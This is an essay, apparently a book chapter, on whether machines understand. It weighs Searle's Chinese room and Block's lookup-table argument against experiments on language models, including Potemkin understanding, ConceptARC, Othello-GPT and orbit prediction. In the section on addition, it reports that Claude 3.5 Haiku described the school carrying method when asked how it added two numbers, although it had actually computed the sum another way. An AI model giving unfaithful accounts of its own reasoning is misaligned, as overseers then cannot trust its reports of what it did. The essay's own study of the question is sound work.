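Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, leave the room, and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, so neither would the system.

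That last step is doubtful. A computer can simulate a second computer that has a virus, and the first need not have the virus even though the second exists entirely inside it. Similarly, a process the man carries out in his head might have an ability that he lacks. Searle considered a version of this in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". That is certainly all the man knows about the Chinese characters, but the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more.

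The systems reply, however, shows only that the system might understand. The only reason to think that it does is the quality of its answers, and Searle complained that this begs the question, because he was challenging exactly that inference. He added that by the same standard his stomach would understand something, since digestion can be described as information processing. The comparison is weak, because a stomach can't hold a conversation about restaurants unless the person interpreting it makes up the replies.

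Searle also found it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone does not. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distrusted such reactions, and wrote in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers are as inhibited "by their sense of silliness as by their insight into logical necessity". The idea that a kilogram and a half of wet cells could understand Chinese also sounds silly, but a Chinese speaker's brain does roughly that.

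People who make the robot reply, which came from Yale, agree that symbols alone are not enough. They would put the computer into a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, and to him they are just more characters. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply has given up strong AI, because they have added something to the program.

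Searle was right about strong AI, but his answer does not show that the robot's symbols lack meaning. A person can see a hamburger even though no single nerve cell in their brain knows that the pulses reaching it come from the eye.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT made the brain-simulator reply. Suppose a program simulates the firing of every nerve cell in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. They argued that if we deny that the program understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the cells with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to open, the water flows in the same pattern as the cells fire, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the pattern of firing and leaves out the brain's power to produce understanding.

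Searle did not identify that power. He thought scientists would have to find out which materials have it, just as they would have to find out whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. In a commentary published with the article, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn showed how strange the consequences could be by imagining that surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that send exactly the same signals. You would go on talking as before and never say that anything had changed, but if the chips lacked the special power, your words would at some point stop meaning anything.

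The third premise is therefore much less secure than the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle defended it by saying that no computer, simply as a computer, has anything the man does not have. But the man has the program only in the sense that he follows it, and according to the systems reply, following a program may not be the same as being the system that results from it. The room shows that a program can give perfect answers without producing understanding in whoever carries it out, but this leaves open whether there is understanding elsewhere.

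### Storms, sums and diamonds

Searle also made an argument that does not depend on the Chinese room. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thought that people who did expect this were confusing simulation with duplication. The Dartmouth conjecture is only that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence, so if Searle is right, it could be true of a machine that has no intelligence.

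The usual answer is that simulated arithmetic is arithmetic. A calculator that simulates a clerk adding up a bill gets the actual total. *Will AI Succeed?* gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program has written real music, even if the music is bad or not much like Bach. For the same reason, the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a real proof.

Searle did not accept the arithmetic example. He wrote that if someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer will print "4", but it has no idea that "4" means 4. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* says that on the weak view of AI, even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. The two sides agree that the total is correct but disagree about whether adding is more than reliably getting correct totals.

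The philosopher John Haugeland compared artificial intelligence to artificial diamonds in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). An imitation diamond is a fake, perhaps made of glass, but a synthetic diamond is a real diamond that was manufactured instead of mined. Haugeland thought that AI researchers wanted the real thing, so "synthetic intelligence" might have been a better name. A jeweller knows what to check, because a diamond is carbon with a particular crystal structure, wherever it came from. It is much harder to tell whether a machine has synthetic understanding or an imitation, because there is no agreed account of what understanding consists of.

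The answer probably depends on the kind of understanding. Grasping why something is so resembles arithmetic, in that a machine that simulates it is also doing it. If a machine can explain why thin ice breaks, work out what would happen with a heavier walker, and find the mistake in a bad explanation, it is hard to say what its grasp lacks. Conscious comprehension may be more like rain, which a computer can simulate without producing any. A complete description of a feeling need not be a feeling, and if consciousness depends on the chemistry of living cells, a program alone could not produce it. Meaning is harder to classify. If a symbol gets its meaning from its causes and its use, a machine can have meanings, but some philosophers think that meaning also requires consciousness.

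### A machine that looks up its answers

The American philosopher Ned Block used a much simpler machine. In 1981 Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason, so his argument bears most directly on grasp of why and does not depend on how anything feels. The machine works as follows:

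1. The programmers fix the length of the conversation, say an hour.
2. They list every remark with which an interrogator could begin, and write one sensible reply to each.
3. After each reply, they list every remark that could come next and write a reply to that, and so on until the hour is up.
4. During the test, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply.

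To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The machine would then converse as well as she does, but Block wrote that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it in advance. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board.

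Shannon and McCarthy, who helped write the Dartmouth proposal, had thought of this long before. In the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), they pointed out that a machine with a complete dictionary of stored responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without matching "our usual intuitive concept of thinking". The American computer scientist Stuart Shieber quotes the passage, and in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he considers Block's version the strongest argument that passing Turing's test is not enough for intelligence.

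Block allowed that intelligent beings could work differently from people, and he thought it would be mere prejudice to call Martians unintelligent because their minds had a different design. He excluded only one way of producing answers, which is merely to look the question up in a list. A table like this would be just as stupid if it came into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, so the fault is not copying itself.

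Some philosophers think the machine's lack of intelligence would show in what it says. Hanoch Ben-Yami's reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, locates that lack in the machine's linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes. One obvious weakness is that a table completed last year contains nothing about this morning's news. Block had already replied that ignorance of the news is not stupidity, and that the programmers could have the machine imitate someone like Robinson Crusoe who has been out of touch for 25 years.

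### The size of the table

Suppose the interrogator uses only 100 words in the whole conversation, from a vocabulary of 1,000. There are 1,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible strings is

1,000^100 = (10^3)^100 = 10^300.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store one string, the programmers would need 10^220 universes. Most of the strings are nonsense, but leaving those out still leaves too many. Shieber assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to 2^5 = 32 equally likely choices for each word. For 100 words, that gives 32^100, or about 10^150 strings, which is still 10^70 for every atom.

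Block was aware of the problem. He roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10^1500 strings, but his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. If "intelligent" simply meant "able to reply sensibly to anything", an unintelligent machine with that ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. The table involves no such contradiction, so the example refutes the claim that behaviour defines intelligence, however many atoms the table would need.

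Shieber accepts this and asks what a test can show in the actual universe. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of entries in the table, so the length of conversation that a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage:

*t* = log₂(*S*) / β.

Here *t* is the time in seconds, *S* is the number of bits the machine can store, and β is the amount of information in a second of conversation. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, β is about 16.7. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out the time for several machines:

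| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physics recognises | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but using only storage near enough for a signal to arrive in time | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | Under 6 seconds |

The first machine has about 5 × 10^183 bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, and dividing 610 by 16.7 gives 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add less than a second. Shieber writes in a short summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a test lasting a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all".

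The programmers could store only some of the conversations and hope that the interrogator happens to choose those. Shieber's answer to this is statistical. Suppose a machine can cope with no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. If an interrogator picks *k* of them at random, the chance that the machine copes with more than three-quarters of these is less than

e^(−*k*/16).

For 100 tests that is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 tests it is less than 1 in 10^27. A machine that keeps passing must therefore be doing something other than looking up complete replies.

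The same reasoning shows that a language model isn't using Block's method in a long conversation. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about a trillion bits in their usual format. The base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40, so at five bits per word, a table of that size could cover every possible remark only up to a length of about eight words.

It doesn't follow that the model understands, because Shieber's calculation rules out only one stupid method, and others need far less storage. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and rearranging sentences. If someone typed "You don't agree with me", it could reply "Why do you think that I don't agree with you?" People who set out to expose ELIZA soon succeeded, but Block suggested that many such tricks combined with a smaller table might do as well as most people. Shieber also leaves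 open the possibility that some other argument against the test could succeed.

Dennett offered a different reply when Block presented an early version of his argument in 1978. He suggested defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, the growth in work that Lighthill had complained about. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how the machine arrives at its replies. He was right, but defenders of behavioural tests can agree that the inner process matters and still hold that behaviour is good evidence of it.

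### Judging by performance

Turing had already defended this kind of evidence in 1950. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had demanded consciousness, saying that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the same is true of other people. He wrote that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of constantly arguing about it. Chen and colleagues made much the same comparison between machines and other people when they argued in 2026 that language models already have general intelligence.

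Turing also imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine points out that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing wrote that examiners ask such questions to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". The questions test whether the candidate knows the reasons for an answer, and they work because nobody can memorise answers to all of them, a point Shieber later made precise.

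Searle thought the comparison with other people missed the point. He wrote that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks understanding is just giving good replies, but it gives no reason to reject the replies as evidence of understanding. Searle partly agreed. He wrote that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thought we would change our minds on learning that it ran a program. But the answer to Vannacci applies here too, because the program may be how the robot understands.

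Dennett went further than Turing and held that once all of a system's abilities are explained, there is nothing left to explain. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he wrote that comprehension comes in degrees and is built from competences, rather than being an extra ingredient that makes them possible. Shieber illustrates the disagreement by comparing illness with fluency. It makes sense to say that a boy who stays home from school with a cough is only pretending to be ill, because illness has a hidden cause, but it makes no sense to say that a man who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour is only pretending to be fluent. Dennett thinks understanding is like fluency in this respect, while Searle thinks it is like illness.

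Dennett's view is convincing when understanding means grasping why something is so, provided that the machine's abilities include coping with questions nobody prepared for. It is difficult even to describe what a machine with all those abilities would be missing. He has persuaded fewer people about consciousness. Many philosophers think that one could explain everything a person does and says when in pain without explaining why it hurts. Dennett replied that what seems to be left out is an illusion, and that fully explaining why people report it would be enough.

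McCarthy applied mental terms even more generously. He wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle considered this fatal to AI as a science of the mind, since a theory in which minds are everywhere can't explain how people differ from thermostats. One can keep much of McCarthy's approach by treating belief as a matter of degree. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold affects a single switch, while a woman's belief that the ice is thin affects where she walks, what she tells her children and whether she trusts the neighbour who said it was safe.

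### The arguments applied to language models

Schank's program used rules that people had written about restaurants, and programmers supplied all the answers in Block's table. Language models have neither handwritten rules of this kind nor a table of programmers' answers. In *Going Whole Hog*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that models such as ChatGPT understand, know, believe and intend. They start with what anyone can observe, for example that ChatGPT answers questions. They then argue that some mental abilities imply others: answering implies knowing, and knowing implies believing. They reject the objection, which Vannacci also makes, that a model only predicts words. Their argument deliberately leaves out consciousness.

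The argument depends mostly on its opening observation. Searle noted that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and he thought such talk proved nothing. He would presumably have said the same about a model that "answers". Cappelen and Dever insist that they mean the word literally. The comparison with the door somewhat favours them, because a door responds in one way to one kind of event, while a model can defend its answer, correct it, or use it to solve a different problem.

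Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) took up the question of meaning in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* According to a widely held theory, people can refer to Aristotle even if they know hardly anything about him, because their use of the name goes back to him through a chain of other speakers. A model learned the name from people's writing, so its use of the name may belong to the same chain. If so, its words could refer to things in the world even if it had no camera or limbs, and the robot reply would be unnecessary. But this is a low standard, because someone who has merely overheard a name can use it to refer to a person and still have very little idea who that is.

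Block's question of how a machine produces its answers is the useful one for judging whether it grasps why something is so. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding. A model may connect different appearances of one thing into a concept, keep track of facts about the world as they change, or replace memorised facts with a principle that connects them. A model that had found the principle behind addition, for example, would work quite differently from Block's table, even if both gave the same sums. Beckmann and Queloz think research on the inner workings of models has found signs of all three levels, but they stress that models differ from people in how they achieve them.

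The most careful recent doubts are about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. He considers conscious AI unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Block argues that consciousness may require particular biological mechanisms, not only the computations they carry out. If so, language models might never be conscious, while some quite simple animals are.

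Seth and Block are closer to Searle than to Dennett, but neither has to claim that computers handle only meaningless symbols. If they are right about consciousness, a machine could explain to anyone why the ice on the pond will break, in words that refer to ice, without any experience of understanding its own explanation.

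## What do experiments show about success without understanding?

Searle's room and Block's table are imaginary machines that give perfect answers by definition. Real models make mistakes, and researchers can examine their inner workings, so experiments can address the narrower question of whether a model reaches its right answers through the ability the test was meant to measure. The results are mainly evidence about understanding in the sense of grasping why something is so, and are not evidence about consciousness.

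### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does in a given test. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. A tired speaker, for example, may garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), point out that either can occur without the other. A student who cheats in an exam performs well without competence, while one who knows the subject may fail because of anxiety.

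The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He asked when a machine's strange mistake reflects a deep difference from people and when it is only superficial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a superficial failure. In a false-belief test, the subject has to say what someone with outdated information will think or do. A model that hasn't been trained as an assistant may fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to different endings of the story may show that it has kept track of the person's mistaken belief.

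Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models nearly always apply the distinction one way. These researchers look for tricks behind a success but accept a failure at face value. Psychologists who study people question both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that the researchers' habit comes from a reasonable wish not to treat machines as human, but they still consider the habit a bias.

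### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes models that correctly answer questions that would convince us a person understood a concept, but then misuse the concept. The name refers to Potemkin villages, rows of false fronts built to impress visitors. In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote words that didn't rhyme. When asked about those words, it correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

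Mancoridis and colleagues start from the question of why exams work for people. Let *f* be somebody's idea of a concept, with *f*(*x*) = 1 if they would accept *x* as correct and 0 if they wouldn't. Let *f*\* be the right idea, and let *H* contain all the ideas, right and wrong, that people actually have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *H*,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

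Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake. But a model may have ideas that are not in *H*. It could then pass the keystone questions and still be wrong about other cases, so the exam would be a poor test for it.

To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they made these errors:

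| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | About 28% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for the first task so that guessing would score 100 per cent, which gave the published figure of 55 per cent. They did not double the other two rates. Models also differed a lot. On the second task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong 23 per cent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent.

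The study had no human control group, so it did not measure how often people who can recite a definition misapply it, as students regularly do. Mancoridis and colleagues instead argue from examples that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes. Some of the test material was also debatable. For psychological biases, the models judged 40 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and their answers were marked against the opinions of behavioural scientists.

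Mancoridis and colleagues checked whether defining a concept was too easy a test of understanding. When they counted only the cases in which a model had also classified several examples correctly, the model was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. So memorised definitions don't fully explain the gap between defining a concept and applying it, though we still can't compare this gap with the one in people.

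They also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, less than 2 per cent. But in another test, where models had to write new questions related to one they had answered correctly, answer them, and then mark the answers, o3-mini's marks were wrong about a third of the time. In one such exchange, a model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the father's grandfather of one and the mother's grandfather of the other were brothers, but then marked that answer as incorrect.

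Some such contradictions may be failures of performance rather than understanding, since people who understand family trees also make mistakes when counting cousins. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the rate of contradictions a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that a model that marks a right answer wrong has also misunderstood something.

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the error rates are poor evidence about the models of late 2026. The newer models may still have a similar gap, however. GPT-6 Astra could no doubt explain why cutting answers short would ruin a comparison of language models, but it made that mistake in its pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

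### Puzzles solved by the wrong rule

Marking answers right or wrong can't show how a model reached them. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked for the rule behind each answer as well as the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid.

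In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 found it. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, where the solver has to pick out the middle colour, Claude got the right answer by luck, using a rule about the second-smallest number among the least frequent ones.

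The models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. People saw only images. The models could also write and run code. In the table, the second column refers to text for the models and to images for people:

| | Correct answers, text | Correct answers that rested on an unintended or wrong rule | Correct answers, images | Intended rule found, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
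| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| People | Not tested | About 7% | 73.0% | Not fully recorded |

Judged by correct answers alone, o3 with text did slightly better than people with images. Models had improved very quickly on these puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives earlier scores of 91 per cent for people and 25 per cent for GPT-4. People's score in the table, 73 per cent, is lower partly because it counts only their first attempts.

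Correct answers from o3 were about four times as likely as those from people to rest on an unintended or wrong rule, though most rested on the intended one. The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26 per cent, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the table shows.

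Some of the models' shortcuts were also possible only because the colours were given as numbers. A person looking at a picture can't sort red and blue by their codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they were given the text, but nobody has tested this. They dispute the claim that high scores on the text version prove humanlike abstraction, and their evidence against it is good.

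With images, judging the models by their answers would instead underestimate their grasp of the concepts. All three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid (four times as often for Gemini), because they had trouble with things like reading the size of a grid from a picture.

Beger and colleagues did not test later models. The closest successor is *ConceptARC at Scale*, for which Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each instead of three. They had no human control group and used only models whose weights anyone can download, so the results don't cover the strongest systems. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right, compared with 10.5 per cent for Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation.

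No model got all ten grids right on as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles. There are two simple stories that this result rules out. If a model either had the right rule or didn't, and always applied it correctly, it would get all ten right on about 63 per cent of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would do so on only

0.63^10 ≈ 0.01,

or 1 per cent. The models were somewhere between these extremes. Perhaps they often had a rule that worked for most grids but not all, or had the right rule and made slips when they wrote out the grid. A single wrong cell made an answer count as wrong, so the scores can't separate the two.

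Mondorf and colleagues also examined activity inside the models. Puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when their rules were otherwise very different. Puzzles about the same spatial concept, such as "inside and outside", showed much less of this similarity. The models had thus formed abstractions that covered many puzzles, but these weren't mainly the concepts the designers had used to sort the puzzles.

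### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses are no help. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits will get as far as Newton.

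They proceeded in four steps:

1. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network of 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next.
2. They checked the predictions on new solar systems. These were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error at all.
3. They gave the network some true values of the force and trained it further to predict the rest.
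4. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted its predictions of the force.

The third step should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law, but it predicted the force poorly. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance from the sun. As a control, Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities. From its predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

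The formulas alone would be weak evidence, because such a program will fit any errors in the predictions. The poor predictions matter more because they show that a network can be nearly perfect at the task it was trained on without learning anything useful for a closely related one.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most results were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, so this resembles Potemkin understanding. But the prompt called the values only "outcomes", so the models had to guess that they were forces. A physics student might miss that too, and no people took the test.

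Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, have since overturned part of the result. They traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. This encoding didn't include the order of the bins, such as that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The network had to learn the order during training, and it never did so well enough to calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

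They then varied how much of the past the network could see. To find out what it had worked out internally, they used a probe, a simple formula that tries to read some quantity off the network's activity:

| Positions the network could see | Fit of the probe for force | Fit of the probe for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |
| 2 | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |

With a long view of the past, the network worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse and continuing it. With only two positions, it worked more like Newton. The reason is in the physics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

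r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where r now stands for the planet's position and a for its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and only the last one bends its path. A network that sees just two positions can't fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration, which for a given planet is proportional to the force.

So networks of this kind can find the force, but Liu and colleagues gave theirs a lot of help. They knew from Newton that two positions would be enough, and they knew which quantity to look for. They also gave every sun the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations the suns had different masses, which can't be worked out from two positions, so limiting the networks to two positions would have made exact prediction impossible. The networks that were given more positions also predicted orbits better, so training that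 rewards only prediction will favour Kepler's method whenever the data allow it.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello, a game in which two players put black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter many squares. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor any description of the board. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

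Othello-GPT nearly always predicted legal moves. Li's team could use probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. When they altered the activity so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This second experiment is more important because a probe may pick up information that a network contains but never uses.

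In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz retell a story in which you are playing a board game and hear legal moves called out from a place where nobody can see your board. You go there and find two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches your game. You would conclude that whoever called the moves was using the seeds to keep track of the board. Block's table stores only finished replies and has nothing that plays the role of the seeds.

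*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a very simple probe is enough to read the board from the model, provided it looks for "mine" and "yours" pieces rather than black and white ones. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with several other language models and found more support for the idea that they form a picture of the board.

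But representing the board is not the same as understanding the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how well Othello-GPT follows the rules. The probability it gave to illegal moves was low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. They also cite an earlier result about a version that learned from real championship games. That version predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a few of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The version that tracks the board well had learned from random games, in which no opening is common enough to be worth remembering.

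Vafa and colleagues also tested networks of several designs on Othello. They trained one further to draw the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had kept as much of the board as it needed for the task it was first trained on. Other researchers they cite have described Othello-GPT's method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb.

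Their results also contain evidence in the networks' favour. They tested networks on new questions about the board, such as which colour had more discs. A network of Othello-GPT's general type that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not. What the first network had learned about the board was incomplete, but it was useful for more than predicting moves.

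### A sum and its explanation

Language models are far larger than Othello-GPT, and researchers can follow only parts of what happens inside them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of these parts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. One of their cases is the sum 36 + 59. The model worked on it in two ways at once:

- **Rough size.** One set of connections estimated that the total was somewhere near 92.
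- **Last digit.** Another set responded to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and favoured totals that end in 5.

Together these give 95. Totals that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five is enough to pick the right one. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

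Anthropic wanted to know whether the steps Claude writes down are the steps it actually takes, or a plausible argument for a conclusion it has already reached. For addition, they were not the steps it took. The model had presumably learned to add by practice and to explain addition from people's written explanations, and nothing in its training forced the two to match.

Does the model understand addition? Part of its method is to remember the sums of last digits rather than complete sums. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, and what it has learned about 6 and 9 helps with 136 + 59 as much as with 36 + 59. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* compares this part of the method to the multiplication tables that children memorise. The school method of addition also relies on remembering that 6 and 9 make 15. Goodfire's *A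 Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a more general method in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has a single mechanism for addition that treats numbers as positions on a circle. For example, six months after August is halfway round a circle of twelve months, at February.

The false explanation is not good evidence against understanding either. Polanyi's cyclist can't say how she stays upright, and people who add quickly in their heads may well describe the method they learned at school. But the false explanation does make a model's account of its own method much less reliable as evidence, which matters for the puzzle study. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules matched their grids in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. But Haiku's explanation also matches its answer, since carrying the 1 gives 95 too. This kind of check can catch a false explanation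 only if the rule it describes leads to a different result.

### Failures that mislead

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The researchers tested models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made harder step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar ones that answer directly, such as DeepSeek-V3.

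Models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays this failure and that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limitations.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author thanked Anthropic's model Claude Opus for "doing the bulk of the writing", but the arguments can be checked whoever wrote them. The reply made three objections.

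The answers were too long. A Tower of Hanoi with N discs takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one:

| Discs | Moves |
|---|---|
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,767 |

With enough discs, the list of moves exceeds the longest answer a model can give. Long before that, even rare mistakes make an error-free solution unlikely. Someone who makes one mistake in every thousand moves has a 36 per cent chance of completing ten discs without error, because 0.999^1,023 ≈ 0.36, and practically no chance with fifteen. They may still understand the puzzle completely. In a small informal trial, several models wrote a correct short program to print the moves for fifteen discs.

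Some puzzles had no solution. In one of the four kinds, pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring program counted these puzzles as failures by the model.

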